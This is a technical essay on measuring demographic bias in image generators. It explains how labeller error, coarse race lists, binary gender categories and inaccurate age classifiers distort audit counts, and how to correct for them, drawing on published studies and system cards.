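$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two people each label 100 faces, calling 50 White and 50 Black, and agree on 90. Chance would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.8. Now suppose each calls 95 faces White and 5 Black, and they again agree on 90. Chance would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about −0.05. Raw agreement is 90% in both cases, but in the second they never agree that a face is Black.

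For the Hispanic category, the Virginia team reported a kappa of only 0.463. This is Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two labellers and can be calculated for a single category, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two figures. When one labeller calls a face Hispanic, the chance that another does too is $p + \kappa(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the share of all labels that are Hispanic. If a fifth of the labels were Hispanic, that chance would be 57%.

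When the labellers disagreed about a Hispanic label, the other label was White 59% of the time and Asian 33% of the time. The two people often disagreed with each other, but Gemini also erred in a consistent direction, using "Hispanic" more than either of them did, including for faces they called White.

An invented example shows what this can do to a comparison with the census. The figures are percentages for a single prompt.

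| Category | Census | Pictures as people see them | Pictures as Gemini labels them |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| Hispanic | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Black | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Asian | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The distance from the census is 0.19 with the human labels and 0.09 with Gemini's. Moving ten pictures in 100 from White to Hispanic more than halves the measured bias and removes the measured shortage of Hispanic people. If an image model already drew too many Hispanic people, the same error would make its bias look worse.

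Relabelling a given share of the pictures can change the distance by at most that share. Flux and Imagen differ by 0.002 overall, so one wrong label in 500 could reverse their order, and the audit can't establish which is closer to the census. Stable Diffusion's last place is much more secure, because it is about 0.14 further from the census than either. To close that gap, labelling errors would have to affect at least seven pictures in 100 from each model being compared, and bring Stable Diffusion closer to the census while moving the other model further away.

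The direction of Gemini's error also helps to sort the findings about individual groups. If Gemini turns some White faces into Hispanic ones, the true surplus of White people from Flux and Imagen is probably larger than the audit reports. Stable Diffusion drew too few Hispanic people for all three kinds of prompt, even with a labeller inclined to overcount them, so that finding looks sound too. Imagen's surplus of Hispanic people on prompts naming places is shakier, since Gemini's habit could produce it. The same habit didn't produce a consistent surplus for the other two models, though, so there may be something in it. (Google makes both Gemini and Imagen, which raises a separate problem of shared errors.)

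The team put American Indians and Pacific Islanders under "Other", partly because general-purpose classifiers are most reliable for Black, Asian and White faces. The audit therefore can't show whether an image model ever depicts American Indians, even in images of places where many American Indians live.

### Lists cut to fit the labeller

Some auditors drop a category because their labeller often mislabels it. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, developed a way to make image models draw a wider range of people. To choose a labeller, they tested three on portraits of six racial groups and two genders, drawn by the image model FLUX. FairFace was the most accurate on race, at 92.8%, but it often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian, so they dropped both groups. They had already merged East and Southeast Asians, which left four categories from FairFace's original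 seven: White, Black, Asian and Indian.

The misreadings may not all be FairFace's fault, because the prompts supplied the reference labels and FLUX may draw Middle Eastern people who look Indian. Either way, the short list affects the score. Sambandham and Schön measure diversity by Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log_4 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pictures in group $i$. The score is 1 when the four groups are equally common and 0 when everyone belongs to one group. Take a model that draws 60 White, 20 Black and 20 Latino people in every 100. If the labeller calls the Latinos Indian, the score is 0.69. If the auditor discards them, it is 0.41. A model that never drew a Latino or Middle Eastern person could still score a perfect 1.

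The list also determines which groups the method can correct for. The method adds a numerical "direction" to the prompt's internal representation to steer the picture towards a group. Sambandham and Schön computed 14 directions: two for gender, four for race and eight for combinations of the two. None is for Latino or Middle Eastern people, so the method does not steer the model towards drawing them.

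Even when a category is on the list, the labeller may not use it properly. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, gave several vision-language models 1,988 faces from FairFace, split equally among its seven groups, and asked them to choose among the seven group names. The table shows the two labels that four of the models gave most often to three of the groups when the pictures were cropped tightly around the face.

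| Model | Latino faces | Middle Eastern faces | Southeast Asian faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | White 37%, Latino 24% | White 45%, Middle Eastern 22% | East Asian 73%, Middle Eastern 14% |
| LaViDa-Dream | East Asian 63%, Black 19% | East Asian 44%, White 26% | East Asian 84%, Middle Eastern 6% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | Indian 37%, White 24% | White 35%, Indian 25% | East Asian 42%, Indian 32% |
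| MMaDA-MixCoT | Indian 35%, White 26% | White 38%, Middle Eastern 25% | White 33%, Indian 30% |

If an auditor switched from LaViDa-LLaDA to LaViDa-Dream, the labels on many Latino faces would change from Indian or White to East Asian. The two models share a training procedure and an image encoder but use different language models. As Atabuzzaman and Thomas argue, ambiguous faces alone would not lead one model to mislabel Latinos as East Asian and another to mislabel them as Indian or White, though some of these faces are hard for anyone to classify.

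These are small open models, and larger ones may well do better. Even the most accurate model tested, InternVL2.5-8B, correctly labeled 90% of Black faces but only 54% of Latino and 42% of Southeast Asian faces. Those figures are for looser crops that left some background in view. The six models of the newer "diffusion" type, which include the last three in the table, always answered with a valid category, so their outputs gave no sign of which labels were wrong.

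Merging categories hides such errors. If the list had a single Asian category, LLaVA's accuracy on Southeast Asian faces would rise from 8% to about 81% without any change to the model. But the auditor could no longer tell whether an image model asked for "an Asian person" draws only people who look East Asian.

### Different groups under the same names

Two auditors can use the same list of categories and still put the same person in different ones. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, examined four sets of face photographs that researchers use to test for bias. All four have categories equivalent to White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each set, assuming that a classifier learns the rules its annotators followed, and then had all four classifiers label the same faces.

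The classifier trained on FairFace agreed with 86% of the labels in its own set and an average of 81% in the other three. The classifier trained on a set called BFW agreed with 90% of the labels in its own set and an average of 72% in the others. It agreed with only 64% of FairFace's labels.

Agreement also varied by category. Averaged over the four sets, Fleiss's kappa among the classifiers was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. On the faces that FairFace labels White, it was 0.44.

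To see which groups cause the disagreement, Khan and Fu collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from each region the categories are supposed to cover.

| Region | More agreement | Less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean 0.96 | Filipino 0.47 |
| Europe | Icelandic 0.94 | Sardinian 0.49 |
| Africa | Gambian 0.89 | Ethiopian 0.58 |
| South Asia | Bengali 0.70 | Balochi 0.35 |

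They conclude that the categories encode stereotypes, and that the classifiers agree so well about Black faces because the data sets contain a narrow range of them. The samples are small, with 27 to 49 faces per group, so the exact values are not very reliable. But the differences between Koreans and Filipinos, and between Icelanders and Sardinians, are too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the annotators followed different rules. The classifiers might instead disagree because each set contains different kinds of faces. To test this, Khan and Fu split each set into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four sets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than the four original classifiers did, despite having far less data. Khan and Fu take this as evidence of conflicting rules. However, the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations,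 because the thirds of a set share its sources and gaps, so their classifiers would tend to make the same mistakes on unfamiliar faces.

In either case, the choice of training set changes the auditor's count. Using more pictures won't solve this, because the errors don't cancel out. In the two sets with several photographs of each person, the classifiers disagreed about some people in picture after picture and hardly ever about others.

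Khan and Fu found that researchers rarely define their racial categories, although written definitions would make the differences easier to trace. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, argue that such uncritical use of race and gender categories makes face databases opaque and less trustworthy.

### Lists with two genders

Lists of gender categories usually have two entries. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) surveyed scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and compared how 19,924 of them identified themselves with what name-based tools inferred. Every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents because none had a category for them. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer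 Science* (2025), a study of collaboration among computer scientists, reports the same limitation for the nonbinary faculty in its data.

This failure barely affects a tool's overall accuracy. The 139 are 0.7% of the survey, so a tool could get all of them wrong and still be 99% accurate. Pipal and colleagues report that the survey also found uneven errors within the tools' two categories. The tools misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and even the best tool misgendered 43% of Chinese women.

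In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) ran a similar test on faces. They put 2,450 public Instagram photographs through face-analysis services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. They had collected 350 photographs for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own pictures.

| Hashtag | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% |
| #man | 97.6% |
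| #transwoman | 87.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% |

*How Computers See Gender* (2019) tested commercial services that label faces as either male or female. The services were right for about 98% of cisgender women and men. Average accuracy across groups falls to 88% when trans women and trans men are included, and to 51% when agender, genderqueer and nonbinary people are added. Accuracy for those last three groups is zero because neither label is correct for them. Newer services may do better for trans men and women, but they will still score zero for the other three groups if they offer only two categories.

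The hashtags record identity, but a two-item list also loses information about perception, because viewers sometimes cannot tell whether a person is male or female. Clarifai's service gave one picture of a young woman a probability of 0.500002 of being female and 0.49997 of being male. An auditor who kept only the more probable label would count her the same as someone labelled female with near-certainty. Clarifai's separate image-labelling service, in which labels don't exclude one another, gave the same picture "boy" at 0.91 and "girl" at 0.904, which at least shows that the case was unclear.

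Gender recognition research has long used a two-item list. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on recognising gender from faces, published between 1995 and 2017. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% treated gender as binary and more than 70% as unchangeable. Among the papers specifically about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical. Keyes also found 12 human-computer interaction papers that had used gender recognition tools, and none of them discussed the problems with these assumptions.

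Audits keep using two genders partly because existing tools do. In 2026, Sambandham and Schön explained that they used two because no data sets or ready-made detectors exist for nonbinary genders. Adding "nonbinary" to a face classifier's list would work poorly, because nonbinary people don't share a look that the classifier could learn. For generated pictures, a better third option is "unclear", which Girrbach and colleagues allowed, although the auditor must then decide how to handle the unclear cases. For real people, only self-report can show who is nonbinary.

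### The case for coarse categories

Auditors have good reasons to use a short list. Laws and official statistics use broad categories, and an auditor who wants to compare pictures with the workforce needs categories that have workforce figures. An auditor who labelled faces Ethiopian or Gambian would struggle to find matching figures for most occupations. Mucher and colleagues chose names, places and occupations for their prompts because US courts and regulators already accept these as indirect evidence of discrimination.

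An audit also needs many pictures to measure how often a model draws a small group. If a group should make up 1% of the people drawn for a prompt, a model that draws it at exactly that rate would still leave it out of 37% of sets of 100 pictures.

*Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* makes a similar case for inferring categories from names. It accepts that self-identification is the most valid measure of identity, but argues that nobody could collect it for a whole publication database. Inference can treat every name the same way, which gives consistent figures for whole research communities even though it doesn't establish how any individual identifies.

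These arguments support using the official list, but several audits use a shorter one. The US census has figures for Hispanic people, American Indians and Pacific Islanders, so dropping Hispanic people or moving American Indians into "Other" makes the comparison with official statistics worse. An auditor can avoid some of this problem by labelling with a longer list and merging categories afterwards. The audit can then report results in the official categories, and anyone who suspects that a broad category hides a difference can check the finer labels.

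Categories with the same name may also differ in meaning. In the census, "Hispanic" is an origin that people report for themselves, and they can be of any race, whereas Gemini applies the label by judging a face. In the study of computer scientists, the racial categories of the name-based tools did not always match the study's expanded version of the census list, so the researchers mapped them by hand. The results therefore depend partly on the researchers' choices.

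Official lists change as well. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the US federal standard, revised it in March 2024. The old standard asked about Hispanic origin separately from race and counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. The revision combined the two questions, made Middle Eastern or North African a separate category, and gave federal agencies until 2029 to adopt the changes.

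A revision of this kind can create an apparent trend when neither the population nor the model has changed. Suppose a city is 60% White under the old standard, which counts people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White, and they make up 4% of the city. Under the new standard, the city is 56% White. An image model whose pictures of the city's residents are 60% White would match the population under the old standard but overrepresent White people by four percentage points under the new one. Part of that difference might come from a labeller that still labels Middle Eastern faces as White.

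To compare results from before and after the change, an auditor can merge the new category back into White in both the labels and the official figures. The change to the question about Hispanic origin is harder to undo, because people may answer a combined question differently. An auditor who has kept the generated pictures can relabel them all with the new list, but a statistical agency cannot go back and ask people a question that was not on the old form.

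## How labelling errors distort a count

Even when everyone in a set of pictures fits one of the categories, the labeller will put some people in the wrong one. The count is still right if the labeller mislabels as many women as men, because the mistakes cancel out. They seldom do, so a labeller with high overall accuracy can still get a count badly wrong.

### From the true share to the measured share

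Let $p$ be the true share of women in the pictures. The labeller correctly labels a share $a_w$ of the women and a share $a_m$ of the men. The pictures it labels "woman" are the women it got right, $p\,a_w$, plus the men it got wrong, $(1-p)(1-a_m)$. The measured share of women is therefore

$$m = p\,a_w + (1-p)(1-a_m)$$

Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, correctly labelled 77.06% of women and 98.12% of men in the generated pictures that Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*. Its overall accuracy was 91.58%, closer to the rate for men because most of the people in those pictures were men. At these rates, if a generator produced equal numbers of women and men, Face++ would label only 39.5% of them as women (0.5 × 77.06% + 0.5 × 1.88%), because in every 100 pictures it would label about 11 women as men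 and only one man as a woman.

The table applies the formula to other generators. Its last two columns show the distance from an even split, which many audits use to measure bias.

| True share of women | Measured share | True distance from 50% | Measured distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| 7.6% | 7.6% | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| 30% | 24.4% | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 0.0 | 10.5 |
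| 64% | 50.0% | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| 70% | 54.5% | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 69.5% | 40.0 | 19.5 |

A generator would have to draw 64% women to appear balanced in the audit. If it drew 30% women among engineers and 70% among nurses, its actual bias would be the same size for both jobs, but the measured bias would be more than five times as large for engineers as for nurses.

### When the labeller adds to a bias and when it hides one

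The errors cancel when the labeller turns as many women into men as men into women, that is, when $p(1-a_w) = (1-p)(1-a_m)$. Solving for $p$ gives the cancelling point:

$$p^* = \frac{1-a_m}{(1-a_w)+(1-a_m)}$$

For Face++, the errors cancel when women make up 1.88 / (22.94 + 1.88), or about 7.6%, of the people being labelled. Face++ mislabels women much more often than men, so its errors cancel only when men greatly outnumber women.

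The formula for the measured share can also be written in terms of this point:

$$m - p^* = (a_w + a_m - 1)(p - p^*)$$

For Face++ the factor in the first bracket is 0.75, so the labeller shifts every share of women a quarter of the way towards 7.6%. The effect on the measured bias depends on the target. If the target is 50%, a generator that draws 30% women is measured at about 24%, which exaggerates its bias. A generator that draws 70% women is measured at about 54%, which hides most of its bias. If the true share is between 50% and 64%, the measured share falls below 50%, so a generator that favours women appears to favour men.

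If a labeller is equally accurate on women and men, its errors cancel out when half the people in the images are women. It therefore measures a balanced generator correctly but makes any other generator look more balanced than it is. For example, if the labeller is 90% accurate on both groups, a generator that draws 20% women appears to draw 26%.

Labelling errors also distort comparisons with workforce figures. If 31% of the chief executives a generator draws are women, its output matches the American workforce exactly, but Face++ would label only 25.2% of them as women.

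Comparisons between generators are safer. If the labeller is equally accurate on both generators' pictures, its errors cannot change which one has the larger share of women, apart from chance. They only shrink the gap, so with Face++ a true difference of 20 points appears as 15. But the errors can change which generator appears closer to an even split. A generator with 60% women is closer to 50% than one with 65%, but Face++ would measure them at 47.0% and 50.7%, so the second would appear closer.

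### Recovering the true share

An auditor who knows both accuracies can run the formula backwards:

$$p = \frac{m - (1-a_m)}{a_w + a_m - 1}$$

For the balanced generator, the correction gives (39.47 − 1.88) / 75.18, or 50%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction removes the systematic error but widens the uncertainty. If the 39.5% came from 400 pictures, chance alone would leave a 95% margin of about 4.8 percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.7518 widens that margin to 6.4 points, so the corrected share could lie between about 44% and 56%. To restore the original margin, the auditor would need about 1.8 times as many pictures.

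The accuracies are themselves estimates. If the figure of 77.06% came from 200 pictures of women, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 71% to 83%, and the corrected share would range from 54% down to 46%. To narrow this range, the auditor would need to check the labeller on more pictures of women; generating more pictures for the audit would not help.

The correction becomes less reliable as the sum of the two accuracies approaches one. If a labeller is right about 60% of women and 50% of men, the accuracies add up to 1.1, so the auditor divides by 0.1 and a margin of error of five points becomes 50. If it is right about 60% of women and 40% of men, the accuracies add up to one. The labeller then labels 60% of each group "woman", so the measured share is 60% for any set of pictures and the auditor cannot use it to recover the true share.

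An impossible result can be a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong. If Face++ labelled only 1% of the pictures "woman", the formula would put the share of women at −1.2%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it suggests that the labeller is more accurate on men in these pictures than the auditor assumed.

### Several groups at once

With more than two groups, the auditor needs the whole confusion matrix. Write $C_{ij}$ for the share of true group $i$ that receives label $j$, and $p_i$ for the true share of group $i$. The measured share of label $j$ is then

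$$m_j = \sum_i p_i\,C_{ij}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m = C^{\top} p$$

and the correction is $p = (C^{\top})^{-1} m$.

The invented labeller from the first section labelled 98% of White, 75% of Black and 90% of Asian people correctly. If the people pictured are 80% White, 10% Black and 10% Asian, its labels give 81.4% White, 8.5% Black and 10.1% Asian. The Asian figure is almost exactly right even though a tenth of Asian people are mislabelled, because enough White and Black people are mislabelled as Asian to replace them. If the people pictured are 40% White, 30% Black and 30% Asian, the same labeller gives 48.2% White, 23.5% Black and 28.3% Asian. The shortfall for Black people grows from 1.5 points to 6.5 although the labeller hasn't changed, so an auditor can't correct every result by adding the same amount.

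The correction fails when two groups receive nearly the same mix of labels. One of the models that Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested called 84% of Southeast Asian faces East Asian. If it labels East Asian faces in nearly the same way, no calculation from its labels can separate the two groups. The auditor also can't estimate the share of a group that is missing from the list of labels, because there would be more unknown shares than measured ones. The number of error rates needed rises from two for two groups to 42 for seven, and each has to come from a large enough sample of the right group.

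### The first close study

*Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021) pointed out that classifier error can make a perfectly fair generator look unfair. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, were the first to study the size of the problem closely. Generated pictures come without labels, so earlier researchers could not compare measured shares with true ones. Teo and colleagues had crowd workers label about 9,000 faces from each of StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, two generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator that can produce faces without a written prompt. They also collected labels for about 2,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion.

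Four classifiers of different designs, trained on photographs of celebrities, labelled the GAN faces. Each result is the average share measured across 30 random batches of 400 pictures. Crowd workers labelled 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces as women.

| Classifier | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Measured share of women | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
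| MobileNetV2 | 93.8% | 97.5% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2% | 97.6% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

Teo and colleagues report the error as a percentage of the true share. For ResNet-18, the error is 3.2 percentage points on a true share of 64.2% women, or 4.98%. Across both GANs and two attributes, gender and black hair, the relative errors ranged from 4.98% to 17.13%. Relative error depends on which group the auditor counts. The same 3.2 points are 8.9% of the true share of men, so errors in percentage points are easier to compare.

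Average accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the error. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 both averaged about 88% accuracy on black hair, but ResNet-34 missed it more often and wrongly reported it less often. Most of the faces had black hair, so ResNet-34 had the larger relative error, at 11.98% compared with 6.84% for ResNet-18.

For Stable Diffusion, Teo and colleagues used CLIP, which labelled 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men correctly. The relative error still reached 9.14%. On the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", only 18.6% of the people were women, so the 2.5% of men whom CLIP mislabelled added about two percentage points to a small share. The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the labelling, since "one person" produced 22.6% women and "a person" produced 54.8%.

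### Were earlier improvements real?

Teo and colleagues compared these errors with the gains that researchers had claimed for methods of making generators fairer. One method, importance weighting, improved the gender balance by 2.35% in relative terms. Two later methods, one of them Teo and colleagues' own, improved on it by 0.75% and 0.32%. All three are smaller than 4.98%, the smallest error in the GAN tests, and Teo and colleagues conclude that the labeller's errors cast doubt on the gains.

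That comparison is a little unfair to the earlier work, because a labeller that understates the share of women by three points for both the old generator and the new one still gets the difference about right. Teo and colleagues' re-test shows this. The measured share of women was 72.7% for a generator trained without importance weighting and 68.0% for one trained with it. After correction, the figures were 73.8% and 69.0%. The bias was slightly worse than the uncorrected figures suggested, but the improvement was real and almost the same size, at 4.8 points instead of 4.7.

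The 0.32% gain, about 0.14 percentage points, is too small to distinguish from chance. Even with 12,000 pictures from each generator and no labelling errors, random variation would leave the difference uncertain by more than one percentage point either way.

### CLEAM and its assumption

Teo and colleagues call their correction CLEAM, for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. It has three steps:

1. Measure the labeller's accuracy for each group on real photographs with known labels.
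2. Label several batches of generated pictures, and average the measured shares.
3. Put that average through the inverted formula, and do the same with both ends of its 95% confidence interval.

For the StyleGAN2 faces, the correction brought the gender figures from all four classifiers to within a percentage point of the truth. For Stable Diffusion, the published results seem slightly more accurate than the method would produce. For the prompt "an individual", Teo and colleagues report a corrected share of 18.7%, but their formula gives 18.3% when applied to the rounded figures they print. Both are much closer to the true 18.6% than the uncorrected 20.3%.

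They also tested CLEAM, the correction method, on mixtures of real photographs with known proportions. One classifier, which judged whether people looked young, correctly labelled 74.9% of young faces and 85.2% of the rest. When 90% of the faces were young, it labelled 69.0% of all the faces as young, and CLEAM corrected this estimate to 90.5%. The correction did not help where the errors already cancelled out. In an even mixture of people with and without black hair, the uncorrected figure was 50.0% and the corrected one was 50.4%.

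CLEAM's confidence intervals are too narrow to describe a generator as a whole. Teo and colleagues drew 30 batches, totalling 12,000 pictures, from about 9,000 pictures for each GAN and far fewer for Stable Diffusion, so many pictures appear more than once. The interval for the Stable Diffusion prompt "an individual" is only one percentage point wide. If the 2,000 Stable Diffusion pictures were divided equally among the four prompts, chance alone would leave an uncertainty of more than three points either way. The intervals are also calculated as if the labeller's accuracies were known exactly.

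The method relies on accuracies measured on real photographs carrying over to generated pictures. Teo and colleagues checked this against their hand labels. For the GANs, nearly all the accuracies differed by less than two percentage points between real and generated faces, and CLIP's accuracies on Stable Diffusion pictures were similarly close.

This was a favourable case because both GANs were trained on the same kind of celebrity portraits that Teo and colleagues used to measure accuracy, and the Stable Diffusion prompts all specified a face. By contrast, BLIP-2's gender labels matched human labels much more often on DALL-Eval's generated pictures than on an existing set of face photographs. An auditor who used accuracies from one of these sets to correct counts from the other would get the correction wrong. Accuracy can also change with the setting in which a person appears.

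### Trying the correction on published figures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives the gender shares that an automated test found in pictures generated from prompts such as "a doctor", but not the labeller's error rates. The table shows the share of women those figures would imply if the labeller had made errors at the rates Teo and colleagues measured for Face++ or CLIP.

| Image model | Published share of women | If it erred like Face++ | If it erred like CLIP |
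|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 14% | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 25.4% | 19.0% |

Either way, both models draw far more men than women, and GPT-4o is closer to balance than DALL·E 3. GPT-4o's exact share is much less certain, because the two corrections differ by over six points.

The race figures are harder to correct. The automated test put Southeast Asians at 0% for both models, in pictures of individuals and of groups. The models may never have drawn Southeast Asians, or the labeller may have called them East Asian. Even in the second case, GPT-4o would have drawn few Southeast Asians, since the test labelled only 2% of its individuals and 4% of the people in its groups as East Asian.

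### Rare attributes in safety tests

Safety tests often count something that should hardly ever happen, such as an image model drawing a person who looks under 18 in response to a prompt that should produce only adults. In the formula, $p$ is now the true share of pictures that show such a person, $s$ is the share of them that the labeller catches, and $f$ is its false-alarm rate, the share of adults whom it labels under 18:

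$$m = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

A hypothetical labeller correctly flags 95% of pictures of people who look under 18 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If 1% of the pictures show someone who looks under 18, it flags 2.93% of all pictures (0.95% correctly and 1.98% wrongly). A developer then improves the audited model and cuts the true share by 90%, to 0.1%. The labeller now flags 2.09%, so the measured share has fallen by only 29%. Nearly all the flagged pictures now show adults, and the measured share would still be 2% if every picture did.

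With this labeller, the developer would also need about 5,500 pictures from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement as a statistically significant difference, compared with about 1,100 with perfect labels.

A small change in the false-alarm rate can reverse the result. If the new version's adults look a little younger and the rate increases from 2% to 3%, the measured share rises to 3.09%, although the true share has fallen by 90%.

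### Age classifiers in developers' system cards

Two of OpenAI's system cards, the documents in which developers describe their safety tests, give accuracy figures for classifiers that judge whether a person is under 18. OpenAI built both classifiers to screen pictures that users upload, but their error rates still show what would happen if an auditor used them for counting.

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports test results for a classifier that detects realistic children in pictures, used with the video generator Sora. The classifier flagged 1,555 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children (97.9%) and 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults (2.6%). Its precision was 81%, meaning that 81% of the flagged pictures showed realistic children. That figure depends on the share of such pictures in the test set, which was about a third. If only 1% of the people in a set of realistic pictures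 were under 18, and the classifier flagged children and adults at the same rates as in the test, 27% of the flags would be right.

Precision on this test also depends on drawings, cartoons and other fictitious pictures of children, which made up 323 of the 366 false alarms. The classifier was right that they showed children, but they counted as errors because OpenAI's policy allows such pictures if they are not sexual.

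The classifier for GPT-4o's image generator labels each picture as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. OpenAI set it to label borderline cases "child". The classifier correctly labelled 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults. Since it identified 99% of all the photorealistic people as photorealistic, it must have labelled nearly all the remaining adults "child", which implies a false-alarm rate of about 20% among adults.

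| True share under 18 | Invented labeller | Sora's classifier | GPT-4o's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.93% | 3.58% | about 21% |
| 0.1% | 2.09% | 2.72% | about 20% |
| 0% | 2.00% | 2.63% | about 20% |

This caution makes sense for a filter, since letting through a harmful edit of a child's photograph is much worse than refusing to edit an adult's. But it makes the classifier useless for counting children when they are rare.

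Correcting Sora's figures would not help much either. With 36 false alarms in 1,370 pictures, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9% to 3.6%. A measured share of 3.58% would then be consistent with any true share from zero to nearly 1.8%, however many pictures the auditor generated.

OpenAI's more recent cards do not give error rates for an age classifier. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 mentions several stages of evaluation for categories involving minors. To decide whether a picture broke its rules, OpenAI ran an AI grader ten times and took the consensus. This reduces random errors, but it does not correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

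The next card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), reports how often prompts designed to break the rules led to an unsafe picture that the safety system would have shown the user. The share was 1.09%, compared with 1.64% for the previous version. The difference is not statistically significant, and the card warns that the automated labels may contain errors. When shares are this low, even rare errors can distort the comparison. If false alarms made up half a percentage point of each figure, the true share would have fallen from 1.14% to 0.59%, a drop of nearly half rather than the reported third.

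### Counting apparent minors in the Grok audits

Two audits in early 2026 used AI to look for apparent minors in pictures that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted on the social network X. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) of AI Forensics collected 20,000 of these pictures and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label the apparent age of each person. The model labelled 2% of the pictures, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger.

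A false-alarm rate of 2% could produce the 2% figure even if none of the people looked that young. Bouchaud checked a sample of 100 pictures by hand, but only for the shares of women and of people in minimal clothing, and a sample that size would contain only about two of the flagged pictures. Bouchaud also examined the flagged pictures by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal clothing, so the result cannot consist entirely of false alarms. Those 30 are a firmer finding than the 2%. They are also a minimum, because the hand check did not cover pictures that Gemini had failed to flag. The 2% is also harder to interpret because the cut-off includes people who look 18 and would be legally adults.

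The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help examine a different sample of 20,000 pictures. It found 101 sexualised pictures of apparent children, according to The New York Times (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group scaled this up to an estimated 23,338 among the 4.6 million pictures Grok had made. Scaling up multiplies any errors along with the real cases. If 20 of the 101 were false alarms, only 0.1% of the sample, they would account for about 4,600 of the estimated total.

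### How accurately software can judge age

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimators on photographs of real people whose ages it knows. In 2014, the most accurate algorithm was off by 4.3 years on average. Ten years later, the best, from Idemia, was off by 2.4 to 2.8 years, depending on the type of photograph. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* adds that Idemia also led when NIST compared results for men and women born in six regions of the world. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026, average errors and differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest algorithms.

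An average error of 2.8 years is small for many purposes, but large when deciding whether someone is under 18. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, an estimator with this average error would put about 28% of 20-year-olds under 18, but only 2% of 25-year-olds and almost no 30-year-olds. The share of adults wrongly labelled as under 18 therefore depends on the ages of the adults in the pictures. In Bouchaud's sample, the median apparent age was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men. The estimator would put about 10% of women aged 22.5 under 18, so most of the adults it mislabelled would probably be women.

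Because age is hard to judge by appearance, shops that sell alcohol sometimes ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. NIST tests algorithms on the same rule, and in May 2026 the best one passed only about 1.7% of minors as old enough. An auditor who used this cut-off would count nearly all the apparent minors, but would also count a great many people in their early twenties as minors.

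Error rates can also differ by race. OpenAI acknowledges in the Sora card that age classifiers may systematically underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups. Suppose a labeller mistakes 6% of adults in one such group for minors, but only 2% of other adults, and an image model draws only adults. If the group makes up 10% of the people drawn, the labeller will label 2.4% of all the people as under 18. If the developer makes the pictures more diverse and the group's share rises to 40%, that figure will rise to 3.6%. The measured share of minors will have risen by half, though only the racial mix of the adults has changed.

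## Errors that depend on what the picture shows

The correction for a miscounted share uses two numbers, the labeller's accuracy on women and its accuracy on men, and applies them to every prompt. That works only if the labeller is as accurate on pictures of firefighters as on pictures of nurses. A firefighter's helmet and mask hide most signs of gender, so the labeller may rely on the uniform instead. Its error rate then changes as the auditor varies the occupation.

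### Two prompts with different shares of unclear figures

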